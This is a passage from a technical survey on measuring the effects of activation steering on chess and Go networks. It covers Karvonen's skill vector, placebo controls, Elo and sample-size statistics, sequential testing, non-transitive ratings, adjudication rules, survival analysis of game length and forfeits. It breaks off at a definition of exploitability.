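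Subtracting the vector caused the largest changes in games from the normal start, but these falls are the least informative results because almost any damage makes a chess player worse. Karvonen guarded against the crudest damage by keeping the share of legal moves above 98%, but a model that played legal moves at random would pass that test and lose nearly every game. For the larger model, he also subtracted the vector across layers 1 to 15, many more layers than he used for adding it. He writes that the vector made from averages did better in all the skill tests, but by his own numbers the vector made from the probe had the larger effect when subtracted. It lowered the larger model to 7.9%, against 11.9% for the vector made from averages, and the smaller model to 3.8%, against 5.5%.

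The paper describes no control using random vectors of the same length, which would have shown how much of the fall comes from merely disturbing the network. The omission matters less for the random-start gain, because random changes to a network seldom make it much better at chess, and amplifying random features in Maia-2 helped only slightly.

A control vector that represents some other feature would be a harder test. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* shows why. In a chess transformer that plays without search, the researchers found a direction for pins, in which a piece can't move because it shields its own king from attack. Changing the activations along that direction shifted the network's forecasts. But a placebo direction, which represented only a king and an enemy long-range piece being lined up, had a larger effect when applied at the same size, even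 though the two directions were nearly perpendicular. For Karvonen's models, a suitable placebo would be a vector that separates long games from short ones, or one popular opening from another, among players of equal rating. If one of those also raised the random-start score from 17% to 43%, the original vector could no longer be called a "skill" vector.

The score could also depend on how illegal moves were penalized, which the paper doesn't specify. The unedited 16-layer model plays legal moves 99.8% of the time. If moves are independent, about 8% of 40-move games would contain an illegal attempt at that rate, and 55% would at 98%, the lowest rate Karvonen permitted. HaileyStormC, who adapted Karvonen's evaluation program, counted a game as lost after five illegal attempts at the same move. If Karvonen did the same, an occasional illegal attempt didn't affect the result, and forfeits probably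 contributed little to the scores.

All the steered scores also come from games against one weak engine, Stockfish level 0. A player can score better against it by punishing its mistakes more effectively, which may help less against an opponent who makes fewer mistakes. Karvonen had already tested the unedited models against several levels of Stockfish, so he could easily have done the same with the steered ones. Sandmann and colleagues rated their shortened versions of Leela in a tournament where every pair of players met in 200 different openings and played both sides of each. The same format would suit steered players.

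### Other attempts to change a chess model's games

HaileyStormC's experiment appears to be the only other published case of a steered chess model scored over whole games. HaileyStormC compared won games with lost games, rather than strong players with weak ones. For each stage of the game, the program subtracted the average activations for lost games from those for won games, then added a multiple of the difference as the Mamba model played. A multiple of 0.8 worked best. HaileyStormC described the results as mixed, with slight improvements in some conditions when the number of random opening moves varied.

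HaileyStormC's attempt is not quite a failed replication of Karvonen's result. Winning differs from playing well, and a vector that separates won games from lost ones may mostly represent whether the position is good. Adding it could make the model play as if it were ahead without improving its moves. The model also had less to regain, because random starts hurt it less. HaileyStormC thought that varying the strength by layer and stage might work better. The attempt does show that a contrast between good and bad results isn't enough to reproduce the large gain that Karvonen found.

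Newer projects control chess models without activation steering, but their whole-game tests would be useful in steering research. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) describes a chess transformer trained to follow a written description of a playing style, which it receives along with the game. Badanin measures success mainly by counting the model's choices over many games, such as how often it castles queenside or trades queens early. One prompt raised queenside castling from 13% to 94% of games against Stockfish. Such counts can confirm a change of style that a match score would miss, and they cover positions that nobody chose in advance.

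Badanin also tried using playing strength as a sign of style. When prompted to attack at all costs, the model should lose more games to an accurate engine because it gives up material recklessly. But it would also lose more games if the prompt made it play badly, so a lower score could have either cause. Badanin therefore treats the measure as only a rough indication. A researcher who steered Leela away from caution and then ran a match would face the same problem.

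Two other features of Badanin's tests would have made Karvonen's results easier to interpret. A chess program restricts the model to legal moves, so illegal moves can't contribute to a change in score. Badanin also gives the margin of error for each number of games, about 50 Elo points either way after 200 games and 30 after 1,000. A match of 200 games would be too short to detect many plausible improvements from steering.

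UniMaia, by Siu and Istead, may be the project closest to activation steering. Badanin describes it as a Leela-based network whose weights stay frozen while a separately trained module feeds in signals computed from text. It controls the opening and the playing strength, among other things. Since the module learns what to add, UniMaia's success wouldn't show that a fixed vector can do the same.

### What researchers have measured in Go

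No one seems to have published match results for a steered Go network. Researchers studying the internals of Go networks have instead measured which parts of a network cause a particular judgement in positions they selected.

The best example is a study of how Leela Zero, an open-source replication of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, handles ladders. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones and the other keeps extending it by one stone, forming a diagonal staircase across the board. When the staircase reaches the edge, the attacker captures the whole group. A defending stone already in its path can save the group, so the right move may depend on a stone at the far side of the board. The researchers studied the network without search and used activation patching to trace how it evaluates ladders to a small set of components. One channel, which holds a single number for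 each point on the board, mattered far more than the rest and appeared almost as early in the network as possible.

An obvious steering experiment would be to raise or lower that channel and see whether the network starts ladders that don't work. The change might barely affect match results, however, because ladders matter in only some games, and a program that searches can follow the chase to the end and check whether the capture works, even if the network's initial output is wrong. KataGo would be a poor subject here because its network receives information about ladders as part of its input.

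Territory may be a better target, since it matters in every game of Go. The developer of a small network trained to predict human moves, but not the score, found activations that closely resemble a map of the area each side is likely to control. Adding a vector that exaggerates one side's territory could affect moves throughout the game, and a match would have a fair chance of detecting the effect.

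## How should a win rate or an Elo shift be read?

Karvonen's skill vector raised the larger model's match score by 2.7 percentage points from the normal start and by 26.5 points from random starts. Those figures don't directly show how much stronger the model became, because a percentage point reflects a larger gain in strength in a lopsided match than in an even one. Elo corrects for this, but an Elo shift still depends on the number of games and the opponent.

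### From points to Elo

If a player scores a share p of the points against an opponent, the gap between their ratings is

d = 400 · log10(p / (1 − p)).

An even score gives a gap of 0, a score of 64% gives about 100 Elo, and 76% gives about 200. The Elo shift from an edit is the gap with the edit minus the gap without it, against the same opponent. The unedited 16-layer model scored 69.6% against Stockfish level 0, which puts it 144 Elo ahead. With the vector added it scored 72.3%, or 167 Elo ahead, so the shift is +23. Applying the formula to all of Karvonen's scores gives these shifts, with 95% margins of error:

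| Model and start | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | +23 ± 15 | −492 ± 18 |
| 16 layers, 20 random moves | +232 ± 16 | −202 ± 24 |
| 8 layers, normal start | +36 ± 14 | −491 ± 23 |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves | +155 ± 17 | −279 ± 29 |

In games from the normal start, subtracting the vector lowered the larger model's win rate by 58 percentage points and the smaller model's by 44, but the two losses are the same in Elo. The smaller model lost fewer points because its win rate was lower to begin with.

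Karvonen summarises the best result as an improvement in win rate of "up to 2.6 times", which is the ratio of 43.2% to 16.7%. That ratio is hard to interpret without the starting score. Going from 1% to 2.6% is a gain of about 170 Elo, while going from 35% to 91% is a gain of about 510. A player that starts at 69.6% can't improve by that ratio, because its score would exceed 100%. The ratio also depends on whether one counts points won or points lost. The steered model won 2.6 times as many points as before and lost 68% as many. Reporting the result as "from 16.7% to 43.2%, or about +232 Elo" avoids both problems.

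Scores close to 0 or 100% are a poor measure of the Elo gap between two players. Moving from 50% to 51% adds 7 Elo, whereas moving from 98% to 99% adds 122. A thousand games without draws estimate the gap to within about 22 Elo in an even match, but only to within about 77 when one side scores 98%. Rare accidents also change the Elo gap more at the extremes. If a more lenient rule on illegal moves had given the 8-layer model 7.5% instead of 5.5% after subtraction, its Elo loss would have been nearly 60 points smaller, compared with 14 for the same gain in an even match.

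At a score of exactly 0%, the Elo formula gives minus infinity, and any finite rating comes from an extra assumption. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), which compares chess engines written by AI coding agents, gives two ratings, −3235 and 1264, for an engine that lost all 50 of its games. Fifty straight losses show only that the gap is probably larger than about 480 Elo. A researcher who gets such a result should switch to a weaker opponent.

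### How many games a match needs

The error in a match score depends on how much the result varies from game to game. If d is now the share of games drawn, the variance of one game's score is

p(1 − p) − d/4,

and the 95% margin on the match score is 1.96 times the square root of that variance divided by the number of games. With 5,000 games, a score near 70% and no draws, the margin is about 1.3 percentage points. Karvonen doesn't report draws separately, so the margins in the table assume there were none, and the real ones are probably somewhat narrower.

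An edit's effect is the difference between two scores, each with its own error. Badanin points out that a difference between two Elo estimates is about 1.4 times as noisy as either estimate. The margin on the 2.7-point gain is therefore about 1.8 points. The vector's effect in ordinary games could be anywhere from about 8 to 38 Elo, so its sign is much more certain than its size.

Near an even score, a 95% margin of error of ±10 Elo takes about 4,600 games if none are drawn. If 60% are drawn, it takes about 1,850, because a draw scores half a point, the same as the average, and adds no variance. Halving the margin takes four times as many games.

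A match with a margin of error of 10 Elo can't reliably detect an effect of 10 Elo. If the true gain is 10, half of such matches will show a gain below 10, and the interval around that result will include zero. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain, the match has to be about twice as long, roughly 9,500 games without draws or 3,800 with 60% draws. These figures are for matches between the edited and unedited players. If both play a third opponent instead, each of the two matches must be twice as long again, so the total number of games is four times as large.

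A short comparison may not show whether a change makes a player stronger or weaker. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small AlphaZero-style network and tested a rule that ends the search early when further search looks unnecessary. The version without the rule scored 1.7 Elo lower in one comparison and 4.2 Elo higher in the other, with standard errors of about 10. These results are consistent with the rule having no effect, but also with it raising or lowering strength by 15 Elo.

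For small networks, computing time is rarely a good reason to stop at a few hundred games. Badanin ran 12,000 games between two chess networks in ten minutes on a machine with four GPUs, using no search and advancing all the games together. The same number of games against Stockfish took about five times as long.

Frequent draws can hide a change in playing strength. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) describes international correspondence chess, where players may generally consult engines. Even the strongest players can hardly gain a meaningful advantage, and ratings at the top have stagnated and converged. Similarly, an edit to a strong engine such as Leela with deep search could clearly worsen its moves but leave its score almost unchanged, because the positions remain drawn. Engine testers often avoid this problem by starting games from openings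 that already favour one side.

### Paired openings and sequential tests

Two players that always choose their most probable move will play the same game every time they meet with the same colours. A match of 1,000 games from the starting position would contain only two different games, one with each colour, and the margins above would be meaningless. Matches between such players therefore usually start from many different openings.

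An opening may favour White or Black, so testers use each one for two games, with the players swapping colours. If the position is so good for White that White wins both games, each player gets one point and the opening has no effect on the match. Pairing would help most after random moves like those in Karvonen's test, which can leave one side far ahead. But the two games of a pair aren't independent, so testers should calculate the error from the spread of the pair totals, which run from 0 to 2 in steps of a half.

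Braun used 50 openings, each played with both colours, and estimated the error by drawing 50 pairs of games at random, with replacement, 10,000 times. For the network without search against a weak setting of Stockfish, the margin of error was 51 Elo, compared with about 60 when the 100 games are treated as independent. For the deepest search, both methods give about 45. Pairing may not have reduced the noise there because the openings were balanced enough that strong players rarely won because of the opening alone.

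Engine developers, including those who work on Stockfish, also avoid fixing the number of games in advance. They use a sequential test, which compares two hypotheses, for example that a new version is no stronger than the old one or that it is 10 Elo stronger. After every result, or every pair, the test adds to a running total:

L = Σ ln[ P(result if +10 Elo) / P(result if 0 Elo) ].

The match ends when L rises above ln((1 − β)/α) or falls below ln(β/(1 − α)). Here α is the accepted chance of passing a useless change, and β is the chance of rejecting one that really gains 10 Elo. With both at 5%, the limits are +2.94 and −2.94. In a match without draws, each win adds 0.0284 to L and each loss subtracts 0.0292. Because a loss counts slightly more than a win, the lead needed to pass grows from about 130 more wins than losses after 2,000 games to about 175 after 5,000.

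If either hypothesis is exactly true, this test takes about 6,400 games on average, while a fixed-length match with the same error rates would take about 13,000. The limits allow the tester to check the total after every game. A researcher who instead runs an ordinary significance test after each batch, and stops at the first significant result, will accept a useless edit much more than 5% of the time.

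A sequential test is useful for deciding whether to keep a change, but it gives a poor estimate of the size of a gain. Matches that pass early tend to be ones where the new version was lucky, so their scores exaggerate how well it plays. A steering study could sensibly use sequential tests to discard bad layers and steering strengths, then play a fresh match of fixed length with the remaining setting to estimate the gain.

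### Why a rating belongs to a pool

Elo's formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 to every player's rating would change no prediction. A rating therefore has meaning only relative to the group of players it was calculated from. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, make this point about the international and US federations and the chess sites, which all use different scales. Badanin warns that Stockfish's built-in Elo scale is not the one used by federations or Lichess.

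The Elo shift doesn't depend on the rating assumed for the opponent, which is one reason to report the shift instead of the rating. If Stockfish level 0 is rated 1300, Karvonen's unedited 16-layer model is at about 1444 and the steered one at about 1467, a shift of 23. If level 0 is rated 1440, they are at about 1584 and 1607, and the shift is still 23.

The choice of opponent can change the estimated rating. Braun tested each version of his network against two settings of Stockfish and calculated a rating from each match. With 100 searches per move, the match against the weaker Stockfish gave a rating of 2328 and the match against the stronger one gave 2456, a gap of 128. At 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 searches, the gaps were 102, 46 and 4, and the stronger opponent gave the higher rating each time. Each rating has a margin of about 55 Elo, so chance alone can't plausibly explain the first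 gap. Braun lists other possible causes, including the frequency of draws, errors in the published ratings of the Stockfish settings and peculiarities of the matchup, but the match results aren't enough to tell which of these contributed.

Braun reports the rating from whichever opponent gave the score closest to 50%, since that estimate relies least on the formula. In a steering study, this practice could mislead if the unedited player faces a weak engine and the edited player a stronger one, because any error in the assumed rating gap between the engines would appear as an effect of the edit. It is safer to play both versions against the same opponents, chosen so that some scores are near 50%.

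### Players who beat each other in a circle

A single rating for each player assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Rock, paper and scissors are not transitive. All three get the same rating, so Elo predicts an even result for every pair, although one always beats the other.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) discusses a cycle of this kind measured among three Go players: a version of DeepMind's AlphaGo that uses its value network, a version that uses its policy network, and Zen, another Go program. The value version beat the policy version in 70% of games, the policy version beat Zen in 100%, and Zen beat the value version in 60%. Elo ratings fitted to these three players and five other versions of AlphaGo predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings.

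If a researcher treated the policy version as an "edit" of the value version and tested both only against Zen, the score would rise from 40% to 100%, which looks like a very large improvement. But the edited player would lose 70% of its games against the value version. The cycle depends on Zen's 60% score against the value version, and it takes about 100 games to distinguish that from an even score. Even if Zen and the value version were equal, though, games against Zen and a direct match would still give opposite results.

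It is harder to establish how common such cycles are. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the construction, players use their early moves on part of the board as a code to identify themselves, then win or lose on purpose according to a fixed list. Nobody would play like that, so the proof shows only that the rules allow long cycles. The paper's broader hypothesis is that cycles are most common among middling players and rare both near perfect play and among players so bad that they lose to everyone. Drawn with strength as height and the number of cycles as width, this pattern looks like a spinning top.

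Sanjaya and colleagues looked for this shape in a collection of over a billion human chess games. They grouped players by rating, treated each group as a single player, and counted cycles of three groups. The number of cycles peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700. By a rough comparison of rating scales, that range would include Karvonen's models and their opponent.

The method counts one band as beating another if its average score is even slightly above half, so chance decides the direction between bands of nearly equal strength and can produce cycles on its own. Where two bands had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled the gap with Elo's own prediction, which can never produce a cycle. The range with the most cycles also has the most players, and therefore probably the fewest filled gaps, so filling gaps this way could account for some of the peak. A cycle among averages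 of many people is also weak evidence that three particular players form one.

For individual players, however, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) found a mainly transitive pattern in *On the Limitations of Elo*. They analysed 4.7 million Lichess games in which a player rated at least 2400 faced one rated at least 2200. When they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times, the largest pattern in the results was fully transitive. Their method leaves out smaller patterns, which may include cycles, and the sample covers only strong players who often meet. The result still makes it likely that cycles are a minor effect in strong human chess. The largest pattern was also transitive in a set of results between Go programs.

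### Elo can fail without a cycle

Bertrand and colleagues show that Elo can misrank players even when strength is transitive. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. A is the best player, since it usually beats both of the others. But when all pairs play equally often, Elo ranks players by their total points. If each pair plays 100 games, B scores 140 points and A scores 110, so B gets the higher rating even though it loses to A more often than it wins.

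This happens because Elo treats rating gaps as additive. If A is 35 Elo above B and B is 512 above C, A should be 547 above C and beat it about 96% of the time, but nothing in chess or Go guarantees that result. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) offers a variant of Elo that preserves the true order of players in transitive games. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) finds that ordinary Elo usually ranks pairs well when players have met only a few times, but may still produce an inconsistent overall ranking from transitive data.

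Bertrand and colleagues' own remedy gives each player two numbers, a strength u and a consistency v. The probability that player i beats player j is

σ( vᵢ · vⱼ · (uᵢ − uⱼ) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A player with high consistency, v, beats weaker opponents more reliably but also loses more reliably to stronger ones. An edit might change v without changing u. The unedited 16-layer model is stronger than Stockfish level 0, so a rise in v alone could have raised its score from 69.6% to 72.3%. If so, the same edit would lower the model's score against a stronger engine. Karvonen's data can't rule this out for ordinary games, but a second match against an engine that beats the unedited model would test it.

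Near-copies in the pool can also distort Elo ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues note that one can inflate a player's rating by adding many copies of an opponent it beats. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) finds that Elo's errors can also grow quickly as players with merely similar results enter the pool. A tournament between versions of one network at twelve steering strengths would be full of near-copies. If one version happened to do well against the others, its rating would rise for a reason largely unrelated to its play against anyone else. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) proposes a method that copies can't affect, but a simpler precaution is to include unrelated opponents and publish the score of every pairing.

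### What a match against one engine shows

A match against one engine measures how an edit changes results against that engine. Applying the result to other opponents means assuming that the effect carries over. Karvonen's gain of 232 Elo from random starts is likely to carry over to some extent, because it is large and probably reflects much better moves. The 23 Elo gain in ordinary games is small enough that a quirk of the opponent could explain it.

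Stockfish level 0 is weak mainly because it is programmed to choose inferior moves. When Karvonen tested it, extra thinking time helped a little at first and then hardly at all. In 1,000 games as White with a tenth of a second per move, it scored 51% against itself with the same time, 45% against itself with ten times as long, and 45% with a hundred times as long. The margin of error on each score is at most about three points. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) cautions that the errors of a strength-limited engine are not human errors. A gain against level 0 may therefore not carry over even to humans of the same strength.

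A direct match between the edited and unedited player avoids that problem and needs fewer games, but it tests the edited player against only one, closely related opponent. The AlphaGo example shows that the result can differ from results against outside opponents. A good test would therefore match the edited player against the unedited one, at least one weaker and one stronger engine, and a player trained on human games. The unedited player would face the same outside opponents. If the edit helps against all of them, cycles and changes in consistency become much less plausible explanations. The edited player could still have a weakness that none of these opponents exposes, which is why researchers also train opponents specifically to beat a fixed player.

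If the edit seems to make no difference, the researcher should check that the match could have detected one. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play* studied whether the best first move in chess depends on the strength of the players. It tested the method on Connect Four, where the first move has a large effect, and simulated smaller effects to see whether the matches could detect them. A steering researcher could do the same by giving one copy of the unedited player a small known handicap, such as a random legal move once in every hundred turns, and checking that the match detects it.

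### The margin of victory in Go

Go normally has no draws. White receives extra points, called komi, for moving second, and komi usually includes a half point, such as 7.5, so one side must finish ahead. Draws therefore can't reduce the variance, and a margin of error of 10 Elo near an even score takes the full 4,600 games.

In Go, a finer measure than the result is the final margin, the number of points by which the winner finishes ahead. If an edit turns 20-point wins into 2-point wins, the match score stays the same, but the average margin falls by 18 points.

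How many games this saves depends on how the margins are distributed. If they follow a bell curve and the edit shifts the whole curve, detecting a small shift in an even match takes about 64% as many games with the average margin as with the match score. The figure falls to 22% when one side wins 95% of the time, so the margin helps most in lopsided matches. Real margins fit a bell curve less neatly, because the capture of one large group can swing the result by dozens of points. A few such games can dominate the average, so the median margin is a useful check.

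A more serious problem is that many Go programs aren't designed to maximize their winning margin. AlphaZero's training treats a half-point win and a 50-point win as equal. A player trained this way will give up points when ahead if that makes the win safer, and when behind it may play risky moves that usually make the loss larger. An edit that made such a player more careful with a lead could win it more games by smaller margins, so it would look weaker if judged by average margin. KataGo also gives some weight to the score, which should reduce this bias but doesn't remove it.

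The two measures therefore capture different things, and for a player that only aims to win, researchers have to use the match score to judge whether an edit made it stronger. If one side wins nearly every game, they can change komi until the unedited player scores about half, then test the edited player at the same komi. This recovers most of the lost precision without relying on margins. But an unusual komi changes what a player needs to do to win, and a network trained on few games with such a komi may play worse for that reason alone.

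## What do game length and unfinished games add?

A match score doesn't show how the games went. An edited player that scores 12% could be getting checkmated by move 15 or holding out until move 70, and those are different kinds of damage. Every game record already includes the game's length, which can help tell them apart but is easy to misread on its own.

### Why length needs the result beside it

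Some of the clearest examples come from chess benchmarks for general-purpose language models, although none of them involves steering. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, had models play 30 games each as Black against an opponent that picks its legal moves at random. Four of the models, with results in per cent, did as follows:

| Model | Average length | Won | Drawn | Checkmated | Lost by failing to follow instructions |
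|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium effort) | 40.1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 (low effort) | 63.5 | 90.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.1 | 0 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 90.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 197.4 | 0 | 96.7 | 3.3 | 0 |

The lengths must be in plies (single moves by one side), because the benchmark stops every game after 200 plies. By length alone, o3 at low effort and Qwen2.5-72B look almost identical, even though o3 usually delivered checkmate and Qwen2.5-72B usually gave replies that the program couldn't carry out. These models are no longer current, but the ambiguity of game length doesn't depend on their age.

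Game lengths therefore have to be averaged separately for each result and compared with those of the unedited player against the same opponent. The overall average can fall even when wins and losses both get longer. Suppose the unedited player wins half its games, in 40 moves on average, and loses the other half in 60. With the edit, it wins 80% of its games in 42 moves and loses the rest in 62. The overall average falls from 50 to 46 because a larger share of the games are wins, which are shorter.

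Longer wins are still ambiguous, because the edited player may be slower to finish or may now be winning difficult games that it used to lose. If the edited and unedited players start from the same set of openings, a researcher can restrict the length comparison to openings from which both won. This removes much of the ambiguity, but it leaves out the games in which the edit mattered most.

Karvonen reports no game lengths, so the published scores can't show whether subtracting his skill vector caused early blunders or a slow decline.

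Game length has another weakness in Go, where many programs resign when their own value forecast drops below a threshold. An edit that lowers the value head's forecasts would shorten games even if it changed no move before the resignation. A steering study could avoid this by turning resignation off or basing it on the unedited network's forecast.

### What early stopping does to the score

Adjudication means ending a game early and assigning the result from an engine's evaluation. Karvonen adjudicated games that reached turn 90 because his models accept at most 1,023 characters, enough for about 92 turns. If Stockfish rated one side more than 100 centipawns ahead, that side won. Otherwise, the game counted as a draw.

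An advantage of 100 centipawns corresponds to a winning chance of only about 59%, so this rule can award a full point for a position worth about 0.59. The errors cancel out if the model is slightly behind at turn 90 as often as it is slightly ahead, but an edit could change that balance. Suppose Karvonen's vector made no real difference to the model's chances, but caused one more game in fifteen to reach turn 90 with the model just over a pawn ahead. The rule alone would then add 2.7 points to the match score, which equals the larger model's entire gain from the normal start. That isn't especially likely, but Karvonen doesn't say how many games reached the limit, so the published results can't rule it out. On the same assumptions, adjudication could account for the gain of 26.5 points from random starts only if nearly two thirds of all games ended this way, which is not plausible.

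Sandmann and colleagues used a much stricter threshold in their tournament between versions of Leela that stop at different layers. Games ended once Stockfish's evaluation passed 1,300 centipawns in either direction, a winning chance of about 99%. This rule should almost never give the wrong result between competent players. But the tournament's weakest players used only Leela's earliest layers, and some may have been unable to deliver checkmate even with such an advantage. For those players, the ratings measure who reaches a winning position first, which is slightly different from who would win if the game were played out.

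The stopping rule can decide the result of a game. If a player is a queen and a rook ahead but only shuffles its pieces back and forth, the Leela tournament would award it a win almost immediately and Karvonen would do so at turn 90. In Kolasani and colleagues' benchmark, the game would be a draw.

A steering study should report how many games ended under each rule, separately for the edited and unedited players. It could also rescore the unfinished games with a second threshold. If an edit's gain shrinks when the threshold rises from 100 to 300 centipawns, part of the gain came from the rule used to score those games.

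### How to count a game that never ended

If a researcher stops a game at turn 90, we know only that the full game would have lasted at least 90 turns. Recording it as 90 makes the average too low, and leaving it out usually makes the average lower still. In a larger set of 60 games by Qwen2.5-Max, Kolasani and colleagues found that 58 reached the 200-ply limit, so the average length of 197.4 plies mostly reflects that limit.

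Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and they use survival analysis to deal with it. Applied to chess, the method looks at each turn t and compares the number of games that end on that turn, d, with the number still in progress, n. The estimated share of games that last beyond turn T is

S(T) = Π (1 − dₜ/nₜ), multiplied over all turns up to T.

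An interrupted game counts towards n until the interruption and then drops out. Suppose a server fault interrupts 20 of 100 games at turn 30, before any game has finished, and 40 of the remaining 80 end at turn 50. The estimated share of games that last beyond turn 50 is then 50%. Counting the 20 interrupted games as finished would give 40%, and counting them as still going would give 60%.

When all the unfinished games stop at the same turn, as in Karvonen's matches, S(T) is the share of games still in progress at turn T. The median length is then known if more than half the games finish before the limit, but the mean isn't, because it depends on how long the unfinished games would have lasted.

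Since wins and losses need separate treatment, the more useful quantity is the share of games won by turn T. If wₜ is the number of wins on turn t, that share is

W(T) = Σ S(t − 1) · wₜ/nₜ, added over all turns up to T.

The same formula works for losses, draws and forfeits. If an edit makes a player win more slowly but just as often, the player's curve for wins will rise later and end at the same height. Treating lost games as interrupted would be a mistake, because a lost game can't become a win later.

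The method assumes that an interrupted game would have continued much like the others still in progress at that point. With a fixed turn limit, the method works for lengths up to that limit. The Leela tournament's rule violates the assumption because it stops games when they are nearly decided, so the method would overestimate their lengths. For that tournament, it would be better to measure how many moves it takes to reach a decisive advantage, which can be observed.

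Timeouts can violate the assumption too. Kolasani and colleagues excluded games against the random opponent if the model took too long to reply, and they suspect that particular positions triggered some of these timeouts. If so, the remaining games were easier than average. They counted timeouts as losses in games against a chess engine.

### Winning positions that a player fails to win

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances after each legal move. Their player chooses the move with the highest prediction, without searching. It plays strong chess but sometimes fails to win from overwhelmingly strong positions.

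The main cause was the training data. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate, but Ruoss and colleagues recorded all such cases as a 100% chance of winning, so training did not favor a mate in 3 over a mate in 15. They also divided the winning chances into 128 ranges, so several moves in a very strong position could fall into the top range. With many moves almost tied, the choice between them was close to arbitrary. The network's input also leaves out its earlier moves, so it could begin one winning plan and switch to another on the next move.

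In a game against a human, the smallest of their main networks could have forced mate in 3 with a knight check. It gave a different check, which forced mate in 5, but nothing ensured that it would follow the same plan on its next turn. The longer the game went on, the more chances it had to make a serious mistake and end up with a draw or even a loss.

The network could also draw by repetition. A chess game can be drawn when the same position occurs three times, but the network's input describes only the current board, so the network couldn't detect that a move would produce the third occurrence. Switching between plans probably makes such draws more common, because moving pieces back and forth tends to recreate earlier positions.

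Ruoss and colleagues added a workaround for each problem. Before the player moves, a program checks for moves that would cause a threefold repetition and sets their predicted winning chance to 50%. This keeps the player from accidentally causing an immediate repetition when it has a better move, but the player still can't plan ahead to avoid being forced into one. For indecision, the program checks whether the five highest-rated moves all have predicted winning chances above 99%. If they do and Stockfish agrees, Stockfish chooses among the five. The full-game results therefore measure the network with some help from Stockfish in finishing games.

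A test on single positions would not have revealed the failure. A mate in 5 and a mate in 3 both win, so a score based on winning chances gives both moves the top score. A stricter test could penalize slower mates, but a slower mate is harmless if the player carries it out. The failure is a sequence of moves that are each good enough to win but together make no progress. Repetition is even harder to test, because the same board can be a win or a draw depending on the earlier moves, which a position given without its history omits.

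An edit could cause the same problem in a player that didn't have it before, for example by making the network rate several winning moves almost equally. This is an inference; no one has reported it in a steered player. Leela has some protection because its input includes the seven preceding positions and marks repetitions, and a third output head predicts how many moves are left in the game. Leela's search can use that prediction to favor shorter wins, but the policy network alone doesn't use it to choose moves.

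The problem would show up in a match only if the games continued to checkmate. Sandmann and colleagues' rule would usually award the win before the problem appeared, and Karvonen's would award it at turn 90. Playing against humans can also hide the problem. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that their player may have earned a higher rating against humans than against other programs partly because humans tend to resign lost positions.

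### How small faults add up over a game

If each move is legal with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of playing n moves without an illegal attempt is qⁿ. At 99.8%, the rate of Karvonen's larger model when unedited, the share of such games falls from 92% after 40 moves to 84% after 90. At 98%, his minimum for steered models, it falls from 45% to 16%. A drop of less than two percentage points in the legal rate for single moves can therefore affect most of the games in a match.

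Whether it affects the score depends on the rule for illegal moves. In Kaggle's chess competition for language models, which Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Game Arena*, a model gets three retries without being told why its move was invalid. It loses the game if the fourth attempt fails. If each retry fails with probability r, the chance of forfeiting on any one turn is (1 − q) · r³. For a game of 40 moves, this gives the following chances of a forfeit:

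| Rule and behaviour on retries | 98% legal | 99.8% legal |
|---|---|---|
| First illegal attempt loses | 55% | 8% |
| Four attempts, player repeats the same move | 55% | 8% |
| Four attempts, half of retries fail | 10% | 1% |
| Four attempts, retries fail as rarely as first attempts | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

Retries make forfeits very rare if each attempt is independent, but they don't help a player that always plays its most probable move and receives the same input each time. An edit that makes the network treat a pawn as missing could easily lead to the same illegal move on every attempt.

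The formula qⁿ also assumes that the risk of an illegal attempt is the same in every game and on every move. If half the games have no risk and the other half have a 4% risk per move, the average is still 2%, but about 60% of 40-move games would have no illegal attempts, compared with 45% under the formula.

The risk also changes during a game. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that illegal and badly formatted moves were concentrated in the later stages, and that they increased markedly for weaker models as the game went on. An edit that makes games longer could therefore cause more forfeits without making the player less reliable in any given position. An edit that makes the player lose quickly could reduce forfeits and appear to improve its legal-move rate, because fewer games would reach the later stages. Legal-move rates should be compared at the same stage of the game.

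A win total can also combine checkmates and forfeits. *ChessArena* (2025), another chess benchmark for language models, reports that Qwen3-8B-Chess won seven games with a list of legal moves and seven without one. With the list, 0.2% of its moves were illegal and all seven wins came by checkmate. Without it, 30.7% were illegal and all seven wins came by forfeit.

Kolasani and colleagues report the share of games that end without such a breakdown, which they call "game duration" although it doesn't measure length. For DeepSeek-R1 against the random opponent, this share was 62.4% and the match score was 32.3%. When they combined its suggestions with those of other models and had another model give the final answer, every game ended normally and the score rose to 62.9%. They attribute the improvement to better instruction-following.

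A steering vector could raise a match score in the same way, by preventing forfeits without improving the player's choice among legal moves. To check, a researcher can repeat the match with only legal moves allowed, as in Badanin's tests. If the gain disappears, the vector reduced forfeits but did not improve the player's chess.

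## Can an opponent learn to beat the edited player?

Stockfish level 0 plays the same way however often it meets an edited player. A human or a learning program could study the player's habits and prepare for them. Game theory has two concepts for measuring how much such an opponent could gain.

The best response to a fixed player is the strategy that scores highest against it. The player's exploitability is how much more the best response scores than any opponent could score against perfect play:

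E(π) = max S(σ, π) − S\*, with the maximum taken over all opponents σ.

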